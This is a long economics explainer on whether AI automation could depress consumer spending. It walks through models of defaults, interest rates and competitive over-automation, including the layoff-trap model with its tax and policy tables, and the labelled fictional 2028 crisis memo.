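Workers in these models have no debt. Many real households have mortgages, which lenders approved because the borrowers had good salaries. Pay cuts could therefore hurt banks and house prices as well as shops. In February 2026, the investment research firm CitriniResearch drew wide attention to this possibility with *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 that looks back on a "Global Intelligence Crisis". The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction.

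Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, use equations to model a similar chain of events. The first version of the paper, from March, was a stress test, which traces the effects of a severe shock without claiming that the shock is likely. In their model, firms replace workers, the workers spend less, and the firms' profit margins shrink. The firms then automate more jobs to protect their margins. New kinds of work for people counteract this spiral, which takes hold only if automation outpaces them.

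AI may affect well-paid office workers more than others, and these workers account for much of consumer spending. Meng and Chen assume that the top fifth of earners account for 59% of it. If that group's income fell by 10% and they cut their spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by about 6%. The cut might be smaller at first because many of these households have savings, but savings would help less if the loss of pay were permanent.

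To show how lost pay could lead to defaults, Meng and Chen consider a borrower with a good credit record whose income is 50% higher than their debt payments, for example $6,000 a month against $4,000. They assume that income varies from year to year, and estimate a 2% chance that the borrower defaults within a year. A permanent 20% fall in income, to $4,800, raises that chance to 18%, and a permanent 30% fall, to $4,200, raises it to 40%. Each further loss raises the risk by more because the borrower has less income left after debt payments.

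These numbers are for an unusual household that spends two-thirds of its income on debt. For a household with the same payments and an income of $12,000, the formula gives a default risk close to zero even after a 30% pay cut. Most borrowers with good credit are closer to this second case. But a household with one earner could default quickly if that person lost their job, even with a modest mortgage.

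Meng and Chen argue that even a large rise in defaults would cause a financial crisis only if the loss of income lasted, many similar borrowers suffered it together, and they could not refinance or renegotiate their loans. AI could bring about the first two conditions if it permanently replaced one kind of worker in a few cities, such as San Francisco and Seattle. The third depends on interest rates, house prices and lenders. House prices fell by 40% in Detroit when its car industry collapsed in the 2000s, and by 30% in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s. Meng and Chen cite both as evidence that a severe local housing slump need not spread to the whole country.

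Falling prices would help displaced workers less if they had debts. AI might make many goods cheaper, so a smaller salary could still buy as much food or entertainment, but a fixed mortgage payment would stay the same. Business loans carry a related risk. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, managed more than $2.5 trillion by 2024. Part of that money financed purchases of software companies at prices based on expectations of steady growth. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product, so their revenue would fall if customers employed fewer people. Meng and Chen note that private credit was fragile before AI and that other shocks could expose the same weaknesses.

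Meng and Chen ran the whole model 2,000 times with different values for its main assumptions. In the typical run, new work for people made up for the jobs lost. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That share depends on the ranges they chose for the assumptions, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Their equation requires workers' and owners' MPCs to add up to one, so they gave owners an MPC of 0.15, although they cite estimates of 0.30 to 0.40. The lower value makes the spiral stronger. They defend it as suitable for a stress test, which they say is not a prediction.

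In the December revision of their paper, Meng and Chen examine whether employment figures already rule out large job losses from AI. Several studies have found no clear fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Meng and Chen compare such results with an extreme case in which employers use all the working time AI saves to cut jobs. In their main estimates for the United States, the employment data are too imprecise to rule out even this case.

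## What keeps total spending up when income moves to owners?

The slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe occurs only if the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, and an actual central bank would react. Owners might also invest their extra income, spend some of their stock market gains or find new things to buy, and governments could intervene. Each of these can support total spending, but some only for a while.

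### Lower interest rates

If the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model becomes a boom. Firms' purchases of new machines drive the boom at first, while consumption dips.

During the building phase, firms want so many machines that the natural rate climbs above its starting level of 5.5%, and the central bank has to raise interest rates. When the building slows, the loss of workers' spending pulls the natural rate down, and solving the model's equations gives a final rate of about 4.7%.

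These figures are returns on machines and buildings, which are higher than the rates a central bank sets. In another version of the model, bonds pay 5 percentage points less than capital because people value assets they can sell quickly. The bond rate then starts at 0.5%, and the fall in workers' spending eventually pushes the natural rate below zero. The central bank can't cut its rate below zero, so sales fall short and firms invest less, as in the slump. So in this model, a strong economy during an AI building boom is not evidence that demand will hold up afterwards.

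Inflation is a problem earlier on. If all the automation happened at once, before firms had built any new machines, output would rise by less than 1% and workers' share of it would fall from 60% to 57%. The average real wage would then have to fall by a little over 4% for everyone to keep a job. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so prices would have to rise by about 4.5% instead. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the automation spreads over several years, which makes the inflation milder. Inflation later falls slightly below target as new machines raise workers' productivity. A central bank that tolerated no inflation would have to keep monetary policy tight at the start and accept unemployment.

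Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, argued that AI would hold prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf accept that effect but argue that AI also pushes inflation up, because firms that need fewer people will employ everyone only at a lower real wage. They expect this upward pressure to outweigh the productivity effect when the new machines are barely better than the workers they replace.

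AI will also reach some industries before others. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, models an economy in which 30% of workers are in a sector that adopts AI and 70% are in one that does not. It compares automation with augmentation, in which AI makes people more productive at their existing tasks, and assumes that either could raise the AI sector's output by the same amount. Some workers lose their jobs in both cases because employers can't cut money wages. Even with augmentation, firms need fewer people for the same output, and prices fall too slowly to attract enough extra customers to keep them all employed.

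The central bank has to cut its interest rate from about 4.2% by 1.48 percentage points after augmentation, or 3.34 points after automation, to get everyone back to work. But 70 cents of every extra dollar of spending goes to the other sector, where everyone already has a job, so that spending only raises prices. Once that sector is at full capacity, lowering unemployment by one percentage point adds about two points of inflation.

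A cut of 3.34 points may not be possible, because the Bank of Canada's rate was only 2.25% at the start of 2026. But the paper's assumptions are harsh. Workers can't change sectors while the shock lasts, and nobody can build or move machines, so firms that all want to automate bid up the price of using the existing ones. If firms could add machines, the rate cut could be smaller. However, Brault and colleagues assume a single typical household, so income never moves from people who spend more to people who spend less. The loss of consumer spending that Fornaro and Wolf describe would add to the effects in this model. Brault and colleagues also warn that a central bank that supports jobs in the AI sector for too long may delay workers' moves to other industries.

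### Investing the owners' savings

Rate cuts work partly by encouraging investment, but owners may invest without them. When Imas sent Trammell his essay, Trammell called it "pretty dumb" because owners were so unlikely to both stop wanting more goods and leave their savings uninvested. Imas answered that this unlikelihood was the essay's point.

In the interview with Patel, the three men discuss rich people who behave quite differently from the owners on the island. Patel says Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but would rather the company build data centres. Elon Musk talks about launching cargo from the Moon. Trammell expects people with such open-ended projects to save the most, and so to own most of the world's wealth in the long run.

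Even if firms want to invest, the amount needed to keep spending up may be too large to be useful. In Imas's extreme case, firms would have to invest $53.50 of every $100 of output. He assumes $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so an economy producing $100 a year has $300 of capital. If $15 a year replaces what wears out, the other $38.50 increases the capital stock by about 13% a year. Output and sales then have to grow just as fast, or sales per machine will fall.

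Imas is surely right that this is unrealistic for an economy growing at 2%, but an economy in which AI doubled output every six years would need about that much investment. People who expect explosive growth therefore have less reason to worry about demand than people who expect AI to replace most workers while growth barely changes.

The required investment also depends on how much owners consume. If they consumed 40 cents of each extra dollar of income instead of 20, with baseline consumption adjusted so that output still began at 100, investment would have to reach about 43% of output. Investment that high is possible, since China has invested more than 40% of its output for most of the past two decades. But China grew much faster than rich countries, and some of its projects earned little.

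In the United States, the top 1% began saving much more as their share of income grew after 1980, but real investment did not rise with their saving, according to Equitable Growth's *Understanding the macroeconomic consequences of rising income and wealth inequality*. Much of the money instead financed borrowing by the bottom 90%, who used it to keep up their consumption.

### Four decades of rising inequality

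That borrowing helps explain how American demand survived a large shift of income to people who save more. *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, by Mian, Straub and Sufi, measures the shift using surveys of household finances from 1950 to 2019. It compares high earners with other people born in the same years, so that an ageing population does not distort the result. The top tenth of each generation saved between 10 and 20 percentage points more of their income than the rest, and by 2019 their share of total income was almost 15 points higher than before the 1980s.

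The extra saving by the top tenth came to between 3% and 3.5% of national income. The effect on total saving was smaller, because other households would have saved part of that money if they had received it. Multiplying the 15-point shift by the gap in saving rates puts this effect at 1.5% to 3% of national income. Even 1.5% is a large amount of spending to replace every year.

The same economists' *Indebted Demand* (2021) explains why replacing lost spending with credit becomes harder over time. Suppose a rich household lends $100 to a poorer one, which spends it on a holiday. Total spending rises by $100 that year. At 5.5% interest, the borrower then has $5.50 less to spend each year. The lender spends only about $1 more each year, because the rich spend roughly one cent a year for each extra dollar of wealth. Total spending is therefore about $4.50 a year lower from then on, unless interest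 rates fall.

In the full model, the top 1% lend to everyone else. When the top group's share of earnings rises by 7 percentage points, roughly the American increase since 1980, the natural interest rate eventually falls by about 3 points. Household debt rises by 80% of GDP, compared with an actual rise of 55% by the 2008 financial crisis. The model assumes that people save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Without that assumption, the long-run fall in interest rates disappears.

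Cheap borrowing raises wages and supports demand if firms invest in machines that make ordinary workers more valuable, but it moves still more income to the rich if the machines replace those workers. AI that mainly automates would therefore worsen the problem described in *Indebted Demand*, although even then borrowing to build productive machines does less harm than borrowing to consume.

Other estimates are much lower. In *Aggregate Demand and the Top 1 Percent*, Auclert and Rognlie (2017) estimate that the rise of the top 1% lowered long-run real interest rates by 0.45 to 0.85 percentage points. In later work, described in Equitable Growth's *Income inequality and aggregate demand in the United States*, they consider a wider gap between earners at every level while interest rates are stuck at the lower bound. They estimate that if earnings inequality rises for one year by as much as it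 has in America since the 2000s, GDP falls by less than 0.2%. Low earners have higher MPCs than high earners, but the relationship is weak.

A permanent rise of the same size lowers output by about 2%, mainly because people save more as insurance when they and their children face larger swings in earnings, as they do in a more unequal economy. Auclert and Rognlie estimate that rising inequality lowered the natural rate of interest by 0.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2013, about a fifth of its decline over that period.

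The two teams agree that a lasting change matters far more than a temporary one, and AI would probably cause a lasting change. They disagree about why people save. The effect on interest rates is large if the rich save because they value wealth for itself, but modest if people save mainly against bad luck, in which case better insurance against job loss would reduce it. In the surveys, the top tenth save much more than others at every stage of life, which supports Mian and his co-authors on the direction of the effect. Their 3-point figure is less certain, because it would leave almost nothing for slower growth and longer retirements to explain.

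### Higher share prices

Both teams mostly studied inequality between earners, but Auclert and Rognlie conclude that a shift from wages to profits *raises* the natural rate. Investors can sell claims to future profits, unlike future wages, which nobody can sell. A permanent rise in profits therefore raises share prices, and people can reach the wealth they want with less saving.

Suppose $100 a year moves permanently from wages to profits, and investors pay $25 for each dollar of lasting yearly profit. Shares are then worth $2,500 more. If owners spend 3.2 cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth, as the study of American counties found, they consume $80 more a year. This would offset the $80 that workers in the earlier example cut from their consumption when they lost $100 of wages. If owners spend only one cent, they consume $25 more, and total consumption falls by $55 a year.

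The lower figure is probably more accurate for the people who own most of the shares. Mian, Straub and Sufi collected estimates for the richest households in seven European countries, which range from 0.3 to 2.8 cents and average about one. The American estimate of 3.2 cents includes shareholders with modest savings, who spend more of their gains. Higher share prices should therefore replace only part of the lost consumption. Investors can also bid up shares years before firms replace any workers, so the extra spending may come while workers still have their wages, and disappear if profits are lower than expected.

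### Cheaper goods and new ones

AI may also make many things cheaper. If the price of tax advice halves, a client who paid $200 now has $100 to spend on something else. Patel and his guests distinguish goods like coal in nineteenth-century Britain, on which total spending rose as the price fell, from goods like insulin and food, which people soon have enough of. The distinction matters a great deal to tax advisers, but total demand depends only on whether the client spends the $100 on something. Lower prices can't help someone who has lost their whole income, and a central bank that aims for 2% inflation would not let prices fall overall.

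Trammell is more optimistic about new products. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting what people would buy in a much richer world. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, the Mongolian would conclude that people would soon have enough of everything except singers. Something similar has happened in computing. The number of transistors in the world has grown more than a trillionfold, but the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, because for decades its price fell faster than people found uses for it. AI may have changed that. Patel notes that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had arrived.

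There is good historical reason to expect new wants, but most past buyers of new goods were wage earners whose pay rose with output. If most income went to a small group of owners, they would have to develop new wants fast enough to replace everyone else's spending. Sismondi raised this question with his example of the master with 10,000 workers, and the invention of air conditioning does not settle it. Space projects like Musk's come closer to an answer, since there is no obvious limit to what a person can spend on them.

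### Governments

The pandemic showed that governments can send out money quickly in an emergency, and Imas thinks a sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be treated as an emergency. He worries more about a slow loss of good jobs. Telephone operators lost their work to machines over about twenty years from 1920, and many ended up in jobs that paid less. A slow loss like this can weaken spending for a long time without any single month being bad enough to force governments to respond.

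The choice of policy also matters. In Auclert and Rognlie's model, budget deficits raise demand because they supply government bonds to people who save out of caution. In *Indebted Demand*, deficits also raise demand for the first few years. Later, if ordinary taxpayers pay the interest and rich bondholders receive it, government debt lowers spending for the same reason household debt does. In the same model, moving income from savers to spenders through taxes and benefits permanently raises the natural rate of interest. Fornaro and Wolf favour subsidies for employing people, which would also reduce inflation by lowering firms' costs.

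### A crash in 2028?

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the fictional memo mentioned earlier, describes a world in which all these forces fail. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. At first, companies lay off office workers, profit margins grow and share prices soar. But the former employees stop spending, so other companies lose sales and buy more AI to cut costs. The memo uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate as spending. Share prices fell in the week the memo came out, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly responsible.

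Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the memo ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Its strategist Frank Flight argued that a lasting fall in demand would require four things at once: rapid adoption, the replacement of nearly all labour, very little new investment and no help from governments. He also pointed out that mass automation would need so much computing power that its price would rise, and firms would keep people wherever they were cheaper. There were about 11% more job advertisements for software engineers than a year before.

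Flight's list is too strict. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a three-point shift in income cuts output by 7% if the central bank fails to respond, even with most labour still in use. Flight's point about computing costs is stronger, because those costs would slow the layoffs and give new jobs time to appear.

The memo's idea of "ghost GDP" is confused, since every sale is somebody's income. If data centres earn large profits, their customers have paid them, and the danger is in what the owners do with that money next. Potential output that nobody produces, like the 9,800 units of food on the island, would have been a sounder idea.

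### The boom of 2025 and 2026

So far, investment has been the main support for American demand. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Early in 2026 they announced plans to spend about $650 billion that year, equal to roughly 2% of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, had accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year.

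Furman's figure is easy to misread as the growth that would have been lost without the boom. Much of the equipment came from abroad, and imports do not add to American output. The boom also competed with other industries for electricity and credit. Furman guessed that, without it, lower interest rates and power prices might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

Rich households spent more as well. Even one or two cents of extra spending per dollar of added wealth comes to a large sum when shares gain trillions of dollars in value.

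In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the early years of automation bring fast productivity growth, a weak labour market and inflation above target. In 2025, American output per hour grew by a little over 2%, compared with about 1.5% a year in the fifteen years before the pandemic. Unemployment edged up to 4.4% by December, and inflation was just under 3%, against a target of 2%. These figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because new tariffs raised prices in the same year.

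Interest rates are also consistent with the building phase. The Federal Reserve's main rate stood between 3.5% and 3.75% at the end of 2025, well above the lower bound. Ten-year government bonds paid nearly 2 percentage points more than expected inflation, whereas at the end of 2019 they paid barely more than expected inflation. These rates suggest that lenders did not yet expect too much saving to weaken demand.

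These years show that an AI boom can lift spending, but not that it can make up for lost wages, because few people had lost their wages to AI. Imas cites work by Yale's Budget Lab that found that AI had barely affected employment, apart from slightly slower hiring of junior programmers. The fall in the measured labour share is too disputed to settle the matter.

### If the investment stopped

Suppose technology companies halved their planned $650 billion of spending and share prices fell by 20%. If half of the cancelled equipment would have come from abroad, American producers would lose about $160 billion of orders, or 0.5% of GDP. Households own about $65 trillion of shares, so they would lose $13 trillion of wealth. They would then cut consumption by $130 billion a year if their MPC were one cent per dollar of lost wealth, or by about $415 billion if it were 3.2 cents. Together, the lost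 orders and lower consumption would reduce demand by 0.9% to 1.8% of GDP, before the people who lost those sales cut their own spending.

A shock of that size could cause a recession, but central banks have dealt with similar ones. After the internet boom collapsed, the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. The recession was mild, although unemployment kept rising until 2003. At the end of 2025 the Fed's rate was about 3.6%, so it could not cut by as much as it did in 2001 before reaching zero.

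If companies stopped building data centres, how long spending stayed weak would depend on why they stopped. If AI had proved less useful than they expected, most workers would still have their jobs and wages, and cheaper credit could revive other kinds of investment, as it revived house building after 2001. If they stopped because they had enough data centres and the software could do most office work, construction spending would end just as wages were falling. Interest rates would then have to stay low for as long as owners saved more than firms wanted to invest.

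## Do competing firms automate more than is good for all of them?

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue that firms would keep automating even if they all knew that laid-off workers spend less. Each firm considers only its own finances, and when it replaces a worker, its competitors bear most of the lost sales. Fornaro and Wolf call this conflict the paradox of productivity.

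### Seven firms with a hundred tasks each

One of their numerical examples has seven firms that share a market. The paper sets the wage at 1, which is converted to $1,000 per task here. Suppose each firm has 100 tasks, and AI can do each task as well as a worker for $300, which saves the firm $700. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so each lost task leaves them $700 poorer. They would have spent half of that in this market, so total sales fall by $350. Because the seven firms divide sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses $50 in sales and its six rivals lose $300 between them.

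Firms also have to install AI for each task, and they start with the easiest ones. The installation cost rises steadily from almost nothing for the first task to $1,000 for the hundredth. A firm keeps automating while the $700 it saves on a task exceeds the installation cost plus its own $50 of lost sales, so it stops at 65 tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $350 of sales they lose between them and stop at 35 tasks each.

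| Each firm, compared with no automation | 35 tasks automated | 65 tasks automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saved on wages, after paying for AI | $24,500 | $45,500 |
| Installation costs | −$6,125 | −$21,125 |
| Lost sales | −$12,250 | −$22,750 |
| Change in profit | +$6,125 | +$1,625 |
| Change in workers' income | −$24,500 | −$45,500 |

Suppose all seven firms have each automated 35 tasks and one automates another. It saves $700, pays about $350 for installation and loses $50 in sales, so it is $300 better off. But if all seven automate another task, each loses $350 in sales and the gain disappears.

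At 65 tasks, workers and owners are both worse off than at 35, although owners still earn slightly more than they would without any AI. With weaker AI, owners can earn less than they would with none. If AI cost $800 per task and nothing to install, a firm would save $200 on each task and lose only $50 in sales, so all seven firms would automate every task. Each would then save $20,000 and lose $35,000 in sales.

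In the paper's notation, *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of AI and *s* = *w* − *c* the saving. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the market, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay, so each automated task costs the market ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* in sales. The friction *k* measures how fast installation costs rise, and *N* is the number of firms. Per task, a firm that automates a fraction α of its work changes its profit by:

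*s*α − (*k*/2)α² − ℓ × (average automation across all firms)

One firm's choice moves that average by only 1/*N* as much as its own rate. Setting the gain from a little more automation to zero gives the rate a firm chooses alone, and doing the same for all firms at once gives the rate that maximises their joint profit:

private rate = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) ÷ *k*

joint rate = (*s* − ℓ) ÷ *k*

With *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, *k* = 1 and *N* = 7, the saving is 0.70 and the lost demand ℓ is 0.35, so the private rate is 0.65 and the joint rate is 0.35. The private rate does not depend on rivals' choices, so a firm gains nothing by holding back, whatever it expects the others to do. The gap between the rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k*, which is zero for a monopolist, 17.5 percentage points with two firms, 30 with seven and never more than 35. More competition widens the gap, but most of the increase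 comes from the first few competitors.

Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, links this to Marx's idea that competition forces capitalists to do things that keep each of them in business but undermine the conditions they all depend on.

### Policies that change the firm's decision

A tax of $300 per automated task (0.30 in the paper's units) makes each firm count the $300 of lost sales it otherwise ignores, so it stops automating at 35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge other policies by whether they also close the gap between how much firms automate and how much is best for all of them.

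| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Jointly best number | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Unconditional basic income | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61 | 35 | 26 |
| Retraining doubles recovered pay to 60% | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50 (members), 65 (others) | 35 | 15 and 30 |
| Tax of $300 per automated task | 35 | 35 | 0 |

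A 40% tax on profits leaves a firm 60% of the gain from automating one more task, so the firm still automates it. A basic income brings every firm more customers whether or not it automates, so it doesn't affect the decision. The extra sales might attract new firms and widen the gap, although doubling the number of firms from seven to fourteen would add only 2.5 points.

Giving workers the profits helps a little. They spend half their dividends in the market, so a fall in sales reduces dividends, which reduces sales again. A firm therefore loses more from its own layoffs, as if it had three competitors instead of six. No firm would give up its profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave up would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

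Retraining slightly increases automation but narrows the gap, because automation does less harm when displaced workers find good jobs. If they recovered all their pay, the gap would vanish. If their new jobs paid 20% more than their old ones, each automated task would add $100 to sales, but the firm that automated it would receive only $14 of that. Firms would then automate about 71 tasks when 80 would be best for them jointly, and the right policy would be a subsidy of about $86 per task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this case unlikely, because displaced workers in the past have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

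They treat the recovery rate as fixed, but it could fall as automation spreads, because displaced workers compete for the same openings or because relying on AI has eroded their skills. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports Takuma Kimura's observation, from his extension of the model, that these two causes lead to the same tax when all firms are alike. With seven firms, each firm's layoffs account for a seventh of the total effect on competition for jobs, which reaches everyone who is looking. Each firm's reliance on AI has its full effect on skills, but only among its own former workers, who are a seventh of all displaced workers.

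The table ranks policies only by how they affect automation. A basic income that left the gap at 30 might still do far more for displaced workers than a tax that closed it. Whether a tax also benefits owners depends on who receives the revenue. Each firm would pay $10,500. If the government returned it all to the firms in equal payments, each would be $6,125 better off than with no automation, as in the first table. If it shared the money among all workers instead, half would come back as sales and each firm would be only $875 better off, compared with $1,625 without the tax. Owners would gain from the tax only if the government returned more than $1,500 per firm to them.

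### Where the lost sales go

In the baseline version, the firms complete the same 700 tasks whether people or machines do the work, and they sell everything they produce, so prices fall when spending falls. The $22,750 in sales that each firm loses when every firm automates 65 tasks is therefore money its customers keep. The joint rate of 35 tasks per firm is best for the seven firms as a group, as a cartel's price is for its members, but customers might prefer more automation.

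The lost sales cancel out when owners, workers and customers are counted together. Each automated task saves the firm $700, while a worker loses $700 of pay and installation adds a cost. So in this example, automating even one task is wasteful if displaced workers' free time is worth nothing. But the waste comes from leaving people without useful work, and a monopolist would cause it too. Bayraktar argues more generally that price changes caused by automation can make an economy inefficient when they interact with missing markets or limits on borrowing, and that economists have to demonstrate this separately.

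Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider AI that produces more per task than a person. Firms then automate partly to take customers from each other, and these gains cancel out when every firm does it. The gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for all of them widens, and the $300 tax is no longer enough. Lower prices also make each dollar buy more, which they acknowledge but leave out of their measure of welfare.

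The baseline also assumes that much of the money freed by automation never returns to the market. Of the $1,000 that used to be a wage, $300 goes to the AI supplier and $700 to installers and owners. If these recipients together spent 35% of the $1,000 at the seven firms, $350 would come back and total sales would not fall. In an extension of the model where owners spend half their profits in the market, the gap narrows only from 30 to 26 points, partly because payments for AI and installation still don't return.

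That might be reasonable for one industry whose AI suppliers are elsewhere. But a laid-off call-centre worker buys very little from call-centre companies. Workers can spend half their income in "the market" only if it includes much of the economy, in which case it also includes much of what owners, installers and AI suppliers buy. The remaining loss depends on how much more of an extra dollar workers spend than the people who now receive the money do.

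Nothing in the model offsets even that loss, because other spending is fixed and no central bank cuts interest rates. If a central bank kept total spending steady, firms as a group would lose no sales, though some industries might lose and others gain. The trap is therefore a more serious danger when interest rates are at their lower bound, or in a city or region too small for a central bank to respond to.

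The baseline also fixes wages, but another extension lets them fall as people lose work. If pay fell from $1,000 to $800 per task, firms would automate 46 tasks and the joint rate would be 22, a gap of 24. Lower pay weakens the incentive to automate but also makes people who keep their jobs poorer.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the trap in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. The sign would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, since cheaper production normally raises profits. They accept that job losses had not reached the necessary scale when they wrote. Falling profits would not be conclusive, because AI could also lower profits by making it easier for new rivals to enter.

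### A region that could go either way

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a similar problem in a single region that shares its currency and interest rate with the rest of the country. Quality-adjusted prices there do not fall when spending does, so firms complete fewer jobs. In the model, a law or design office with a human team earns more from each dollar of sales than an automated one, because clients pay more for its work. But it has to pay salaries even when business is slow, while the automated office pays for AI only as orders arrive.

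Suppose a firm selling local services keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales before payroll with a full team and 70 cents if AI does much of the work, but automating cuts its payroll by $200,000. The team is worth keeping if sales exceed $1 million. If every firm keeps its team, each has sales of $1.05 million and earns $10,000 more than it would by automating alone. If they all automate, workers lose $200,000 in pay per firm and spend $100,000 less on local services. Each firm's sales fall to $950,000, and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn $10,000 less. Both situations can last because no firm gains by switching alone, but with these numbers each firm earns $80,000 more when they all keep their teams.

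This changes the policy conclusion. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms go back to automating as soon as the tax ends. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms could pay firms with teams, and the payments could stop once the teams were back, because every firm would then want to keep its own. But rebuilding teams costs money, and if too few survive, the best policy is to let automation continue. Local ownership doesn't necessarily help, since AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms. The recovery also depends on firms continuing to earn more from each dollar of sales with teams than with AI. If AI became good enough that clients no longer paid extra for people, there would be no high-employment outcome to restore.

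### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) also conclude in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too much, but their argument does not depend on lost customers. Displaced workers take a long time to move into other work and can borrow only a little in the meantime. Suppose a bookkeeper retraining as a nurse would repay $1,300 in three years for $1,000 today, and a wealthy shareholder would lend the $1,000 for a repayment of $1,150. Both would gain from the loan, but few lenders will lend to someone without a salary.

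The firm that replaced the bookkeeper compared its costs and savings over time using the return its shareholders expect, which does not reflect how badly the bookkeeper needs money now. Slower automation partly makes up for the loan the bookkeeper cannot get, because it leaves workers with more income in the early years, though output is lower later.

This argument holds even if the government has no preference for redistribution, and the problem would remain even if a central bank kept total spending steady. In the working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy would raise welfare by 4%. They find that slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous. The tax would be temporary. Zorzi has suggested ending it after about 40 years, when displaced workers will have found other jobs or retired.

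Displaced workers can also delay each other if they compete for the same training places and job openings. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) estimates the resulting loss at the peak of displacement. In its middle case, each additional displaced worker causes a loss worth 2.51 years of average earnings, of which about 1.22 years falls on that worker and 1.29 on others trying to move to new work. With half as much capacity to absorb displaced workers, the loss to others rises to 1.85 years, and with twice as much it falls to 0.31. A firm planning layoffs has no reason to count this loss to others, which can occur even if the firm's sales never fall.

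## If spending holds up, will it pay for human work?

Total spending can hold up while the part that pays for human work disappears. In the version of the island story where machines build palaces for the owners, everything sells but nobody has a job. How much human work a dollar of spending supports depends on what the buyer chooses and how producers make it, and AI could change both.

### Three effects on work

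Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of a new machine. The machine takes over tasks that people used to do, which reduces demand for labour. It also lowers costs, so firms sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Over time, new tasks may appear that people do better than machines. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that about six in ten jobs Americans hold today did not exist in 1940. But new tasks help workers only if people are hired to do them, and an AI that learned as quickly as a new recruit could do them from the start.

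The second effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose 100 tax preparers complete 10,000 returns a year at $500 each, and their pay is the only cost. Software then halves the time each return takes, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is 1.5, purchases grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8. If it is 0.5, they grow by a factor of about 1.4.

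| | Before | Elastic demand (1.5) | Inelastic demand (0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price of a return | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| Returns sold | 10,000 | 28,300 | 14,100 |
| Total spending on returns | $5.0 million | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Tax preparers | 100 | 141 | 71 |

In the inelastic case, 29 preparers are out of work, and whether anyone hires them depends on what the clients buy with the $1.5 million they save.

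An elasticity above 1 is enough to save the jobs only because pay is the whole cost. If pay were 60% of the cost and the rest were rent and equipment, halving the labour would lower the price by only 30%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry would then employ 85 people, and it would need an elasticity of about 1.9 to keep all 100. If the software did nine-tenths of the work, the industry would have to sell ten times as many returns to keep everyone, which would take an elasticity of about 3. Demand may therefore grow enough to protect jobs when automation is modest but not when it replaces most of the work.

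Imas tells Patel that economists lack good data on these elasticities. He takes the growing demand for senior software engineers as a sign that, for now, people want enough extra software to keep developers busy.

Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. Research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which Imas summarises, compares bookkeeping clerks with warehouse workers. Accounting software automated the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work was more specialised and better paid, but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems automated the skilled parts of warehouse work, which opened the job to more people and lowered the pay.

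### More machines, or machines that do more

Adding more machines of an existing kind has a different effect from using machines for new tasks. Suppose labour receives $60 of an economy's income and capital $40, and the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same. Each machine then earns less relative to a worker, and the size of that drop determines whether labour's or capital's share of income grows.

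Capital and labour are gross complements if an increase in capital relative to labour lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. For example, say capital's share starts at 40% and the number of machines per worker doubles. If firms can do little with extra machines unless they also have extra people, the income per machine might fall by 75% relative to wages. Total income from machines would then halve relative to total wages, and capital's share would fall to 25%. If firms can easily use machines in place of people, the income per machine might fall by only 29% relative to wages, and capital's share would rise to about 49%. Wages rise in both cases because each worker has more equipment, so pay can rise even when labour's share falls.

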